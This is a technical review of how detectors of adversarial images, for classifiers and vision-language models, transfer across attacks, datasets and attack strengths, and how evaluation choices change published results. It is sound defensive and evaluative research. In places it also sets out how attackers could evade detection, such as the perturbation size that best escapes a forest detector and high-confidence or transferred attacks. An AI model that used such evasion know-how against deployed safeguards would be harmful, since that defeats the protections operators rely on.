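On ImageNet with LID features, the forest trained on PGD had an AUC of 96.1% but an accuracy of 50.3% on C&W. Both figures can be right, because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUC does not.

Suppose at most 5% of a forest's trees vote "adversarial" on any benign image and at least 90% do so on any PGD image. The usual threshold of 50% separates the two perfectly. Now suppose C&W images get between 10% and 30% of the votes. Every C&W image scores higher than every benign image, so the AUC is 1. But none reaches the threshold, so the detector labels them all benign.

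The actual forest probably failed in this way. Its benign inputs came from the same source as in training, so it presumably still classified nearly all of them correctly. If so, an accuracy of 50.3% on a balanced test means it detected fewer than one C&W image in a hundred, and its F1 would be close to zero.

The problem also occurs on CIFAR-10, and better features can make it worse. With a wide residual network, the forest trained on DeepFool ranked BIM images perfectly with either LID or multiLID features, but its accuracy was 87.8% with LID and 53.6% with multiLID.

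An operator can fix this kind of failure without examples of the new attack by setting the threshold at the score that 5% of benign validation images exceed. In the made-up forest, that threshold would be at most 5% of the votes, which is low enough to catch every C&W image. No threshold can fix a reversed ranking, such as the one behind the AUC of 28% when a detector trained on DeepFool is tested on AutoAttack. Cross-attack results are therefore most useful when they include both the AUC and the accuracy or F1 at a threshold fixed beforehand.

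### Linear detectors within families of attacks

Harder and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10 with logistic regression throughout, so their results show how much the features matter when the classifier stays the same. They divided the attacks into two families, FGSM, BIM and PGD in one and DeepFool and C&W in the other, and tested only within each family. These are some of the AUCs, in per cent:

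| Training attack → test attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Image spectrum | Activation spectra, magnitudes | Activation spectra, phases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM → BIM | 74.3 | 100 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 89.6 |
| BIM → FGSM | 75.1 | 20.0 | 99.8 | 100 | 87.7 |
| BIM → PGD | 88.8 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 100 | 99.5 |
| DeepFool → C&W | 64.9 | 84.6 | 55.3 | 76.9 | 90.1 |
| C&W → DeepFool | 86.4 | 84.5 | 59.3 | 33.1 | 90.9 |

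With suitable features, a linear classifier detects an attack absent from training almost as well as one it was trained on, provided both belong to the same family. A classifier using the phases of the activation spectra scored 90.1% on C&W after training on DeepFool, and 93.3% after training on C&W itself. A classifier using the image spectrum transfers well among FGSM, BIM and PGD. It hardly detects DeepFool or C&W even when trained on the same attack, so little can transfer between those two.

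The Mahalanobis detector shows the largest asymmetry. It ranked BIM images perfectly when trained on FGSM, but scored 20.0% on FGSM when trained on BIM. Its features may partly explain this difference. Harder and colleagues chose a different input adjustment for each attack, 40 times larger for FGSM than for BIM, and they don't say which one they used in the transfer tests.

The detector that uses the magnitudes of activation spectra gave reversed results between two attacks with nearly the same aim. It scored 33.1% on DeepFool when trained on C&W, compared with 80.3% when trained on DeepFool. There were far more features than training images, so many different sets of weights would have fitted the C&W data, and some of them could easily fail on DeepFool. Transfers between such similar attacks are the easy ones. Harder and colleagues don't report the more difficult tests from FGSM to C&W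 or from DeepFool to PGD.

### Newer detectors

Yang and colleagues put a radial-kernel support vector machine, a small neural network and boosted trees on the same 51 image features in their FeatureLens study of December 2025. They used FGSM, PGD, C&W and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs. Each attack set had 3,000 attacked and 3,000 normal images. Averaging the results over the four training attacks gives:

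| Classifier | Accuracy, same attack | Accuracy, other attacks | AUC, other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 98.1% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Neural network | 99.5% | 94.2% | 99.3% |
| Boosted trees | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.6% |

The support vector machine was the least accurate classifier on familiar attacks and the most accurate on unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues call boosted trees the best overall in transfer, which is true of AUC. This suggests that the trees rank new attacks better but have a less suitable threshold. When trained on PGD and tested on C&W, for instance, boosted trees had an AUC of 99.80% and an accuracy of 91.60%, while the support vector machine had 98.68% and 98.00%. The averages for unfamiliar attacks also include a mixed test set that contains the training attack, so they don't measure transfer alone.

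The lowest scores came from training on C&W and testing on DAmageNet, where the three accuracies were between 86% and 90%. Yang and colleagues say they reserved DAmageNet for testing, but their results also list it as a training set.

The study has no linear baseline, so it can't show whether non-linearity helps on new attacks. Yang and colleagues' proof that their features are linearly separable constructs a separate boundary for each pair of clean and attacked images. This is possible for any two different points, so the proof doesn't show that one boundary would work for all images. If one did, logistic regression would be the natural classifier to try. They also compare FeatureLens with two earlier detectors, whose average accuracies on new attacks were between 82% and 86%, but those detectors use different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier.

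Simple image statistics work surprisingly well on C&W, given that Harder and colleagues got an AUC of only 56.1% on that attack using the image spectrum. Larger images, a stronger version of C&W, or a difference in how the clean and attacked images were prepared could explain the gap. A difference in preparation would also help the detector transfer, and a placebo test like the one described for LID would check for it.

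Two other recent detectors build on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and texts similar lists of numbers. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves CLIP fixed. It adds a small two-layer network that adjusts CLIP's image features, and it learns the wording of two text prompts, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones. The detector classifies each image by which prompt fits it better.

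One group of researchers attacked photographs of faces in eight ways and published the detector's results for every pairing of training attack and test attack. Six of the attacks are FGSM, BIM, PGD and three variants that add a random first step, momentum or random changes to the image. When the detector was trained on any one of these six, its accuracy on all six was at least 99.5%. The exception was TIPIM, an attack designed to hide people's identities from face recognition. After training on FGSM, the detector's accuracy on TIPIM was 94.47%, and its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 84.39%.

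The accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of clean and attacked images. Across the matrix, the pairs of accuracy and macro-F1 fit a test set with about 7% clean images and errors that are nearly all missed attacks. With that mix, flagging every image would give an accuracy of about 93%, not far below the detector's 94.47%. But 94.47% also implies that the detector caught about 94% of TIPIM images with hardly any false alarms, which is a good result for an unfamiliar attack. All eight attacks follow the base network's gradient, so the matrix gives no evidence about attacks such as C&W. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the final classifier.

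In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a wider range of attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They compared each image with 70 general prompts about things like animals, vehicles and food. They summarised the similarities in 43 features, including how the similarities changed when the image was slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A neural network with three hidden layers then classified the image.

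For the cross-attack test, they trained this network on PGD alone. They used three datasets and three versions of CLIP, and the AUCs on new attacks ranged from 90.13% to 99.81%. Averaged over the nine combinations, they were:

| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| C&W | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| Flow | 99.6% | 92.8% |

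The loss grows as the attacks become less like PGD. It is 1.6 points for AutoAttack, which consists partly of PGD variants, and 6.8 points for the flow attack, which bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours. On Tiny-ImageNet, one of the three datasets, the researchers replaced the standard AutoAttack with a simpler 20-step iterative attack. MI-FGSM also resembles PGD, since it is an iterative gradient-sign attack with momentum. C&W may have been easier to detect than usual, because the researchers set its confidence margin κ to 10, which pushes images past the class boundary. They report no accuracy or F1 for the cross-attack tests, so a threshold failure like the one on ImageNet would not show.

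Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested a much simpler detector that uses only CLIP's confidence in its most likely class, so it has no second-stage classifier to train on attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, it had a higher AUC than the PGD-trained network in 8 of the 12 cross-attack comparisons. The network had the higher AUC in all 12 comparisons on STL-10, another set of small photographs, and in 10 of the 12 on CIFAR-10.

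## Does the gain hold on other datasets, networks and attack strengths?

Researchers can test a CIFAR-10 detector on ImageNet by retraining it on attacked ImageNet photographs or by running it unchanged. Retraining shows whether the training method works in more than one setting, but only running the detector unchanged tests whether what it learned on CIFAR-10 transfers.

Most results reported on several datasets come from retraining the detector for each one. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate multiLID detector for each of their 30 combinations of dataset, network and attack. Their CIFAR-10 detectors could not have run on ImageNet, because they take 260 features and the wide residual network for ImageNet supplies 340 from its 17 layers. VGG-16 also supplies 260, but a forest's cut-offs for one network's fifth layer would mean little for another's.

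Retraining is the relevant test for an operator who protects one known network and can attack it to produce training examples. Transfer matters if the images change after deployment, an update replaces the base network, or attackers prepare their images on their own network.

### How much room the baseline leaves

The older detector's score limits how much a new one can gain. On CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network, plain LID had an AUC of 100.0% on FGSM and 60.7% on DeepFool in the multiLID study. A perfect detector would therefore gain 39.3 points on DeepFool and nothing on FGSM.

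The average gain depends heavily on which attacks a study includes. A perfect detector gains an average of 6.6 points over five attacks as easy as FGSM and one as hard as DeepFool, but 32.8 points over one easy attack and five hard ones. Nobody knows how often real attackers would use each method, so no single mix is the right one, and the separate results are more informative than their average.

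The baseline also matters when only the classifier changes. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, trained logistic regression and random forests on the Fourier features of Harder and colleagues. They used the same type of wide residual network on four datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images, one of them a set of celebrity faces called CelebA-HQ. These are the F1 scores on PGD, with logistic regression first and the forest second:

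| Dataset | Spectrum of the image | Spectra of the activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% → 95.2% | 96.7% → 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.0% → 95.2% | 96.8% → 98.7% |
| ImageNet, reduced | 74.7% → 78.8% | 100% → 99.7% |
| CelebA-HQ, reduced | 71.4% → 69.0% | 79.5% → 91.5% |

With the activations, the forest changes F1 by less than 2 points on the first three datasets, where logistic regression already scores at least 96.7%. It adds 12 points on the faces. But the forest doesn't always help where logistic regression scores low. With the image spectrum, logistic regression has its lowest score on the faces, and the forest scores even lower there.

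A new detector can also lose its advantage on the hardest attacks, where the baseline has the most room for improvement. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) modified the Mahalanobis detector so that outliers affect its covariance estimates less and each class can have its own covariance. Their version matched or beat the older detectors on easier tests, such as FGSM and BIM on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector on C&W and DeepFool with CIFAR-100.

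Zhang and colleagues suggest that the covariance estimates became unstable with so many classes. This is plausible, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The standard detector avoids the problem by estimating one covariance from all the classes together. The paper shows these results only as a heat map, so the size of the loss is hard to judge.

### Points gained and errors removed

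Another way to express a gain is as the share of the remaining error it removes. For AUC, the error is the share of adversarial-benign pairs that the detector ranks in the wrong order, or 100% minus the AUC. Raising the AUC from 80% to 90% halves the error, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%, even though that adds only 1 point instead of 10.

The two measures can rank the same gains in opposite orders, as they do in the benchmark from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022). Its attacks replace words in a text so that a language model misclassifies the text. The benchmark supplies the same attacked texts for every detector, which removes one common source of differences between papers.

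Yoo and colleagues compared two detectors that fit a Gaussian to the activations of normal texts in each class and flag texts that are unlikely under it. The older one uses all the activations and all the training texts. Their own compresses the activations to 100 features and leaves outliers out of the fit. Neither trains a second-stage classifier on attacks, so the gain comes from the density estimate. Averaged over two language models and three or four attacks, the AUCs were:

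| Dataset | Older detector | New detector | Points gained | Error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 94.0% | 97.6% | 3.7 | 61% |
| AG-News, news items | 92.5% | 96.0% | 3.5 | 46% |
| SST-2, short film reviews | 79.9% | 85.9% | 6.0 | 30% |

The new detector gained the most points on SST-2 but removed the smallest share of the error there. Half the SST-2 reviews have 16 words or fewer, which may give any detector less information.

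Neither measure is enough by itself. A gain near an AUC of 100% looks trivial in points but can look huge as a share of the error removed. With 200 attacked and 200 benign inputs, a rise in AUC from 99.90% to 99.95% halves the error, but it can come from a single attacked input moving above 20 benign ones in the ranking. The remaining error may also include some that no classifier could remove. On the two-sided feature discussed earlier, the highest possible AUC was 96.7%, so a rise from 90% to that limit would remove only two-thirds of the error. Reporting the scores before and after lets readers calculate both measures.

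The ranking of the detectors was more stable than the size of the gain. The new detector had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, attack and language model. But when each detector's threshold let it flag 10% of normal texts, a detector that looks for rare words had a higher F1 than the new detector in five combinations, all with the PWWS attack. On IMDB with the language model BERT, the rare-word detector had an AUC of 90.8% on PWWS but 70.9% on BAE, an attack that uses a language model to choose its replacements.

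### Larger changes are easier to detect

For attacks with a fixed budget, strength usually means ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A larger ε makes the base network easier to fool but also leaves more for a detector to find. RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by how well they withstand attacks, most commonly uses AutoAttack with ε = 8/255.

In their AutoAttack study, Lorenz and colleagues argue that this setting is unrealistically strong. On CIFAR-10, a random forest using the image's spectrum detected every AutoAttack test image at 8/255, but judging by its F1, it also flagged about 8% of benign images. The same kind of forest missed 53% of DeepFool images and 43% of C&W images, with F1 scores close to those of guessing. All three attacks fooled the unprotected network every time.

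The result means that a detector's score at 8/255 comes from examples that are easy to detect. The forest was also trained on AutoAttack examples, which nobody had designed to evade it. None of this makes RobustBench a poor test of how well a network withstands attacks without a detector, which is what it is meant to measure.

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller changes. The table gives AutoAttack's success rate on CIFAR-10 and the F1 scores of logistic regression (LR) and the random forest (RF):

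| Largest change | Attack success | Image, LR | Image, RF | Activations, LR | Activations, RF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 100% | 91.8% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 83.4% | 92.3% | 91.0% | 88.8% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 69.3% | 82.4% | 83.6% | 79.0% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 57.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% | 62.8% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 52.7% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 50.0% |

(The original table has some of the image results for 0.5/255 in the wrong columns. The order here is the one that agrees with the attack's success rate.)

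With the image spectrum, the forest's lead grows from 4.5 points at 8/255 to 13.1 at 2/255, then shrinks to 2.9 at 0.5/255. Both classifiers do well at the largest attack size and detect little at the smallest, where there is little signal for a better classifier to use. Comparing them only at 8/255 or only at 0.5/255 would therefore miss most of the forest's advantage.

With the activations, the forest does worse at every attack size, and the gap grows from 1.2 points to 8.6 as the attack weakens. The results in Lorenz's thesis were similar, so it is unsafe to say, without naming the features, that forests help most against weak attacks.

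Very small changes are hard to detect, but they also fool the network less often. Lorenz and colleagues account for both effects by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses. Against the forest with the image spectrum, the result is 0% at 8/255, 9.8% at 2/255, 14.9% at 1/255 and 9.6% at 0.5/255, so an attacker would do best with 1/255 among the sizes tested. Against logistic regression on the same features, the best size is 2/255, where 29.9% of attempts succeed and escape detection.

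This combined measure ignores false alarms. Against DeepFool attacks on reduced ImageNet images, logistic regression on the image spectrum missed only 0.3% of attacks, apparently by flagging almost everything. Its F1 score was 66.6%, close to the 66.7% that flagging every input in a balanced test would give. The combined measure would have made this detector look excellent, but Lorenz and colleagues list its value as missing.

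### Image resolution

AutoAttack at 8/255 is easier to detect in larger images. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, the forest with the image spectrum missed 11.0%, 4.3% and 0.7% of the attacks. One likely reason is that the limit applies to each pixel, so the total change grows with the number of pixels. If every colour value moves by 8/255, the L2 distance from the original is about 1.7 for a 32-pixel image and 7.0 for a 128-pixel one. DeepFool and C&W, which minimise the total change, were almost undetectable at all three resolutions.

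Lorenz and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks appear to become more detectable as resolution increases. Their results with smaller perturbations don't support this as a general rule. At 1/255, the forest's F1 with the activations was 89.2% at 32 pixels, 89.7% at 64 and 80.6% at 128. At 0.5/255, it was 76.6%, 72.0% and 71.2% for the same resolutions. Each resolution presumably needed its own trained base network, so resolution was probably not the only difference.

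Results on small images can therefore understate or overstate how well a detector works. A detector may look weak on CIFAR-10 but easily catch the same attack in large photographs, or it may rely on a large total change to the image that a careful attacker would avoid.

### More confident attacks can be harder to detect

With C&W, strength can mean the confidence margin κ. Raising κ made detection harder for LID detectors, even though it generally requires a larger change to the image, which might be expected to make detection easier, as a larger ε does.

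Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the base networks and LID code that Ma and colleagues had released. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each value of κ, they trained one detector on attacks with that value. They also trained a detector on all five values together, with five times as many attacked examples. These are the AUCs for C&W on CIFAR-10:

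| κ | Trained on the same κ | Trained on all five values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 83.2% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 82.1% |

Ma and colleagues tested C&W only at κ = 0, the value at which LID does best. At κ = 40, the detector caught only 40% of attacks, down from 89%, even though it was trained on attacks with that setting. This is possibly because a high-confidence attack moves the activations deep into the wrong class, where the image's neighbours resemble those of an ordinary member of that class.

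Training on mixed confidences did not solve the problem, because it lowered the AUC in 27 of the 30 comparisons by Lu and colleagues. The comparisons included the C&W attack and two versions of another attack, EAD. Most of the loss on CIFAR-10 was at low confidence. The AUC for C&W fell by 14.9 points at κ = 0, but by less than 1 point at κ = 30 and 40.

Part of this loss may come from the classifier. Ma's code uses logistic regression, which would do badly if low-confidence and high-confidence attacks shifted the LID features in opposite directions, as in the earlier two-sided example. In that case, a non-linear classifier, which Lu and colleagues did not try, might recover much of the 14.9 points lost at κ = 0. It would probably help less at κ = 40, where even a detector trained on that setting did poorly.

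Attack sets can differ even when they share the same method, dataset and κ. EAD produces several candidate images and keeps the one with the smallest change. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, the LID detector's AUC was 93.9% when EAD measured the change by the sum of absolute pixel differences, and 82.2% when it used a measure combining absolute and squared differences.

### Moving a detector to new images

Real transfer tests can reverse the ranking of detectors. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests detectors for a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The new detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It selects the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacked images compared with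 clean ones, then counts how many are active for the image being tested.

The paper compares it with two alternatives. One measures whether an image's activations are closer to the average for clean images or the average for attacked ones. The other, an earlier detector called PIP, trains a support vector machine on the model's attention maps, which record how strongly the model connects different parts of its input. The test images came from two collections of everyday pictures and one of medical images. These are the average F1 scores over three attacks, with the first two detectors combining measurements from three layers:

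| Detector | Same dataset | New dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average activations | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Sparse features | 97.3% | 94.4% |
| PIP | 95.0% | 79.4% |

The detector using average activations led the one using sparse features by 0.7 points on familiar datasets but trailed it by 12.2 points on new ones. Researchers who only compared detectors retrained for each dataset would have chosen the one that transfers worse.

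Two of the detectors failed in opposite ways when they moved from medical images to everyday ones. On one attack, the detector using average activations caught every attacked image but had a precision of only 51%, so it also flagged about 95 of the 100 clean ones. PIP rarely raised a false alarm but caught only 34% of the attacks. The sparse detector also raised too many false alarms, though fewer than the first. It was set to flag 2% of clean images, but after training on medical images it flagged about 20% of the clean images in one everyday collection on two of the three attacks.

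Clean images from the new dataset would be enough to reset such a threshold. The paper reports no AUC, so it is unclear how much of the loss would remain after the reset. The three detectors also use different features, so the results don't show whether a linear or non-linear classifier transfers better between datasets.

### Attacks made on another network

An attacker without access to the protected network can prepare images on a similar one and hope they fool both. Lu and colleagues tested LID detectors on such images. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 1.0% of C&W images at κ = 0 and 17.7% at κ = 40. Lu and colleagues concluded that LID has limited ability to recognise these attacks.

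Those rates understate the detector's performance, because most of the images failed to fool the protected network. The network still labelled 96.3% of them correctly at κ = 0 and 84.5% at κ = 40. The published figures imply that, among the images that did fool it, the detector caught almost none at κ = 0 but between 38% and 51% at the higher settings. When the attacker used the protected network itself, the detector caught 89% at κ = 0 and 40% to 65% at the higher settings. Using a different network therefore reduced detection sharply at κ = 0, moderately at κ = 10 and hardly at all from κ = 20 upwards.

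A newer detector, from *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), did much better in a similar test. It rounds each pixel value up or down to an adjacent prime number according to a secret key. It then compares an image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours in the base network's activations. An attack should disturb the two sets of neighbours differently. Six numbers summarise the mismatch, and a support vector machine with a radial kernel classifies them.

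This detector was trained on attacks against ResNet-18, a common image network, and tested on attacks made with a different network, FourierNet. Its accuracy was between 87% and 98% on six attacks, while a Mahalanobis detector scored between 51% and 64%. It did worst on Square Attack, where its accuracy fell to 87%, from 97.6% on attacks against ResNet-18. It still caught 93% of the Square Attack images but also flagged about 19% of benign ones.

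The size of the gain over the Mahalanobis detector is uncertain because some of the detector's reported figures are inconsistent. For Square Attack on ResNet-18, Kaul and colleagues report that the detector has an accuracy of 89.1% but an AUC of 0.55. Its precision and recall imply a true-positive rate of 0.89 at a false-positive rate of about 0.12. Since an ROC curve never falls, the AUC must be at least 0.89 × 0.88, or about 0.78.

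The new detector's settings may also need retuning for each network or dataset. Increasing the number of neighbours from 8 to 10 lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%. Kaul and colleagues chose a radial kernel over linear and polynomial ones for its validation accuracy, but they don't report the scores of the other two. A linear kernel might have transferred to FourierNet just as well.

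## How does the evaluation protocol change the verdict?

Many papers compare a new detector with LID, but published LID scores on CIFAR-10 vary widely. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues reported F1 scores of 47% to 53% for LID on the four attacks that make up AutoAttack. In the later multiLID study, Lorenz and colleagues reported 89.4% for LID on AutoAttack. Both papers used logistic regression, the same type of wide residual network and a maximum change of 8/255 per pixel.

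A detector's gain over LID depends on which of these scores a paper uses. On APGD-CE, the first attack in AutoAttack, the 2021 detector based on activation spectra had an F1 of 96%, 43 points above LID's 53%. If LID had scored 89.4%, the lead would have been under 7 points.

### Where the LID scores diverge

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | 2021 AutoAttack paper | multiLID study |
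| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack set | Each attack run on every image | The four attacks run in sequence |
| Layers used for LID | Not stated | 13 activation layers |
| Images | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Base network's accuracy | 94% | 96% |
| F1 of LID | 47% to 53% | 89.4% |

The attack sets probably overlap more than this suggests. The later attacks in the sequence run only on images where the earlier ones failed, and attacks on an unprotected network rarely fail, so APGD-CE probably produced nearly all the images in that set. LID's F1 on APGD-CE alone was 53%, so the attack set explains little of the gap. The number of images is also unlikely to be the cause, because logistic regression on LID learns only one weight per layer.

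The choice of layers or a fault in the 2021 experiment could explain more of it. The Mahalanobis detector also did badly there, with F1 scores of 46% to 49%, although flagging every input in a balanced test would give 67%. In the multiLID study, the same detector had an AUC of 99.7% on PGD, a close relative of APGD-CE. A shared problem in preparing the two baselines seems more likely than both sets of features failing to distinguish these attacks.

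LID's scores on BIM show the effect of layers more directly. Lorenz and colleagues quote an AUC of 95.2% from *Class-disentanglement and applications in adversarial detection and defense* (2021), then report their own attempt to reproduce it. These are the AUCs for LID on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Source of the LID score | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published in 2021 | 93.6 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
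| Reproduction, outputs of three blocks | 90.3 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| 13 activation layers, ablation | 99.8 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 98.8 |
| 13 activation layers, main results | 99.5 | 96.9 | 99.1 | 91.2 |

The reproduction fell 17 points short on BIM, and changing the layers brought the score back to 95.7%. Lorenz and colleagues had inferred the original layers from the earlier paper's released code, so the reproduction may not have used exactly the same ones.

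The last two rows come from the same paper and nominally the same setting, yet they differ by 6 points on PGD and nearly 8 on C&W. For C&W, the main results have a variance of 63.6 over three draws of test images, which is a standard deviation of about 8 points. Some disagreement between papers may therefore be due to chance.

Lorenz and colleagues describe their reproduction as slightly better than the published results in some cases, although all four of its AUCs are lower. The apparent improvements are in the "true-negative rate" column. Researchers often measure this rate with the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, but the new figures cannot all have been measured that way. One Fourier detector in the same table has a true-negative rate of 96.3% and an AUC of 99.99%. If it passed 96.3% of benign inputs while catching 95% of attacks, its AUC could be at most 99.8%. The published and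 reproduced rates may therefore be different measures.

### Choices that must match

Two scores are comparable only if the experiments made the same choices about at least the following:

| Choice | Common options | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed attacks | Keep or drop | A failed attack may leave little to detect |
| Noisy benign inputs | Include or omit | Without them, a detector can succeed by recognising any alteration |
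| Layers | A few blocks or many activation layers | They changed LID's AUC on BIM by 18 points |
| Tuning budget | Equal or unequal | More attempts bring more chances of a good score |
| Number of detectors | One per attack or one for all | One per attack assumes that the operator knows which attack is coming |

A detector's measured detection rate depends on whether the researcher counts failed attacks, in which the base network still labels the altered image correctly. Suppose an attack succeeds on 45% of images, and the detector flags 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Its detection rate is 90% if the researcher drops the failures and 46% if they are kept. LID's detection rate on images made with another network was only 1.0%, largely because Lu and colleagues had kept the failures.

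Noisy inputs can also lower F1 just by enlarging the benign class. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of benign inputs has an F1 of 90% on a balanced test. Adding one noisy copy of each benign image doubles the benign class and lowers F1 to 86%, even if the detector flags the noisy copies at the same rate as the originals.

### Per-attack and mixed-attack tests

In per-attack testing, researchers train a separate detector for each attack and test it on new images from the same attack. In mixed-attack testing, they train one detector on examples of every attack and usually report its score on each. Mixed-attack testing does not assume that the operator knows which attack is coming, but the detector is still trained on every attack in the test.

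Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, ran both tests and a third that left out whole groups of attacks. Their detector records which parts of the base network respond to an image and how those parts connect. It stores the record as a graph and classifies it with a graph neural network, which combines information from connected points.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with six attacks. Three were white-box attacks, which use the base network's internal details: FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack. The other three, Square Attack, SPSA and SIT, were black-box attacks, which do without those details. For the per-attack tests, they trained on 800 benign and 800 attacked images and tested on 200 of each. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent:

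| Attack tested | Trained on that attack | Trained on all six | Trained on the other group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 96.75 | 99.75 | 100 |
| PGD | 97.75 | 99.75 | 96.67 |
| APGD-DLR | 97.50 | 99.75 | 100 |
| Square | 98.00 | 99.75 | 98.33 |
| SPSA | 98.50 | 100 | 98.33 |
| SIT | 99.00 | 100 | 98.33 |

The mixed detector beat all six specialised ones, possibly because it had more attacked examples to learn from. But when Lu and colleagues trained LID detectors on attacks with mixed confidence levels, the AUC usually fell.

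Ben Hmida and colleagues state that the mixed-attack test does not measure performance on unseen attacks, and they avoid calling the detector "attack-agnostic" on that evidence. All the tests were also fairly easy, because the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255.

The comparison between NeuroTrace and CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector, uses mismatched protocols. The reported detection rates on PGD are 99.75% for NeuroTrace and 90.09% for CIGA. The NeuroTrace figure matches the accuracy of the mixed detector, which had trained on PGD, whereas CIGA uses one-class classifiers, which train only on normal inputs. The NeuroTrace detector trained only on black-box attacks had an accuracy of 96.67% on PGD. Using that figure would reduce the lead from 9.7 points to 6.6.

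### Leave-one-attack-out tests

In a leave-one-attack-out test, the researcher trains the detector on every attack except one, tests it on the missing attack, and repeats this for each attack in turn. In the cross-attack matrix described earlier, the detector trains on only one attack at a time, so that test is usually harsher. Leaving one out better matches the situation of an operator who has examples of many known attacks and worries about the next one.

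The result depends on which attacks remain in the training set. Leaving out PGD proves little if BIM remains, because the two are so similar. A stricter test leaves out the whole family of similar attacks. Researchers also have to choose the features, settings and threshold without using the left-out attacks.

NeuroTrace's third test comes close to this, since it leaves out three attacks at once. The detector's accuracy was 96.67% to 100% across both directions. On three of the six attacks, it did better than the detector trained on that attack. This is less surprising given that the percentages are consistent with tests of only about 30 benign and 30 attacked inputs, where one error lowers accuracy by 1.7 points.

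The split is also less demanding than it sounds. Ben Hmida and colleagues grouped the attacks by what the attacker knows, but attacks that differ in this way can still leave similar marks. All six attacks work within the same limit on the change to each pixel, and none searches for the smallest change that works. The multiLID detectors transferred worst between attacks with a fixed limit and attacks that search for the smallest change, such as DeepFool and C&W, so a test that held both of these out of training would be more demanding.

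### Worst-case tests

Average detection rates can hide how often an attacker with several methods would get through. Suppose a detector catches each of three attacks on 95 of 100 images. It catches all three on 95 images if it misses the same five each time, but on only 85 if the misses never overlap. If the misses are independent, the expected share is 0.95³, or 85.7%, and with 13 attacks it would be 51%.

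In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a test. They attack each image in several ways, drop the attempts that fail to fool the base network, and count a detection only if the detector flags every remaining copy. For AUC, this means giving each image the lowest detector score among its successful attacked copies, because any threshold that flags that copy also flags the rest.

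The evaluation grouped attacks by the type and size of the permitted change, with up to 13 attacks in a CIFAR-10 group. Many attacks came in four versions with different objectives. One version raised the network's error on the true label (cross-entropy), two moved its predicted probabilities away from their original values, and one made the network uncertain, using a score called Gini impurity.

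Three of the five detectors tested learn from attacked images. These are LID, NSS, and Feinman and colleagues' density and uncertainty detector. NSS uses natural scene statistics, which are regularities found in ordinary photographs. Feature squeezing and MagNet learn only from normal images. Granese and colleagues trained the first three on PGD with a maximum change of about 8/255, then tested them on all the other attacks. MEAD's scores therefore reflect both unfamiliar attacks and the worst-case rule.

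The rule alone can change which detector looks better. These are average AUCs on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for PGD attacks that limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes:

| Detector | Cross-entropy version only | All four versions, worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 75.4 |
| Density and uncertainty | 70.0 | 50.9 |
| LID | 69.6 | 50.8 |
| NSS | 67.4 | 62.9 |
| MagNet | 49.8 | 49.6 |

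LID leads NSS by 2 points on the usual version of the attack but trails it by 12 when it has to detect all four versions. Both detectors were trained on the same attack, so the reversal comes from the choice of test.

Averaged over all types of attack, the worst-case AUC on CIFAR-10 was 71.8% for NSS and 64.0% for LID. On MNIST, it was 90.7% for NSS and 85.4% for LID. LID's average on CIFAR-10 is raised by its AUC of 88.0% on one attack, which rotates and shifts the image. Granese and colleagues tested this attack by itself, and it makes up a quarter of the average. Without it, LID's average would be 56.0%.

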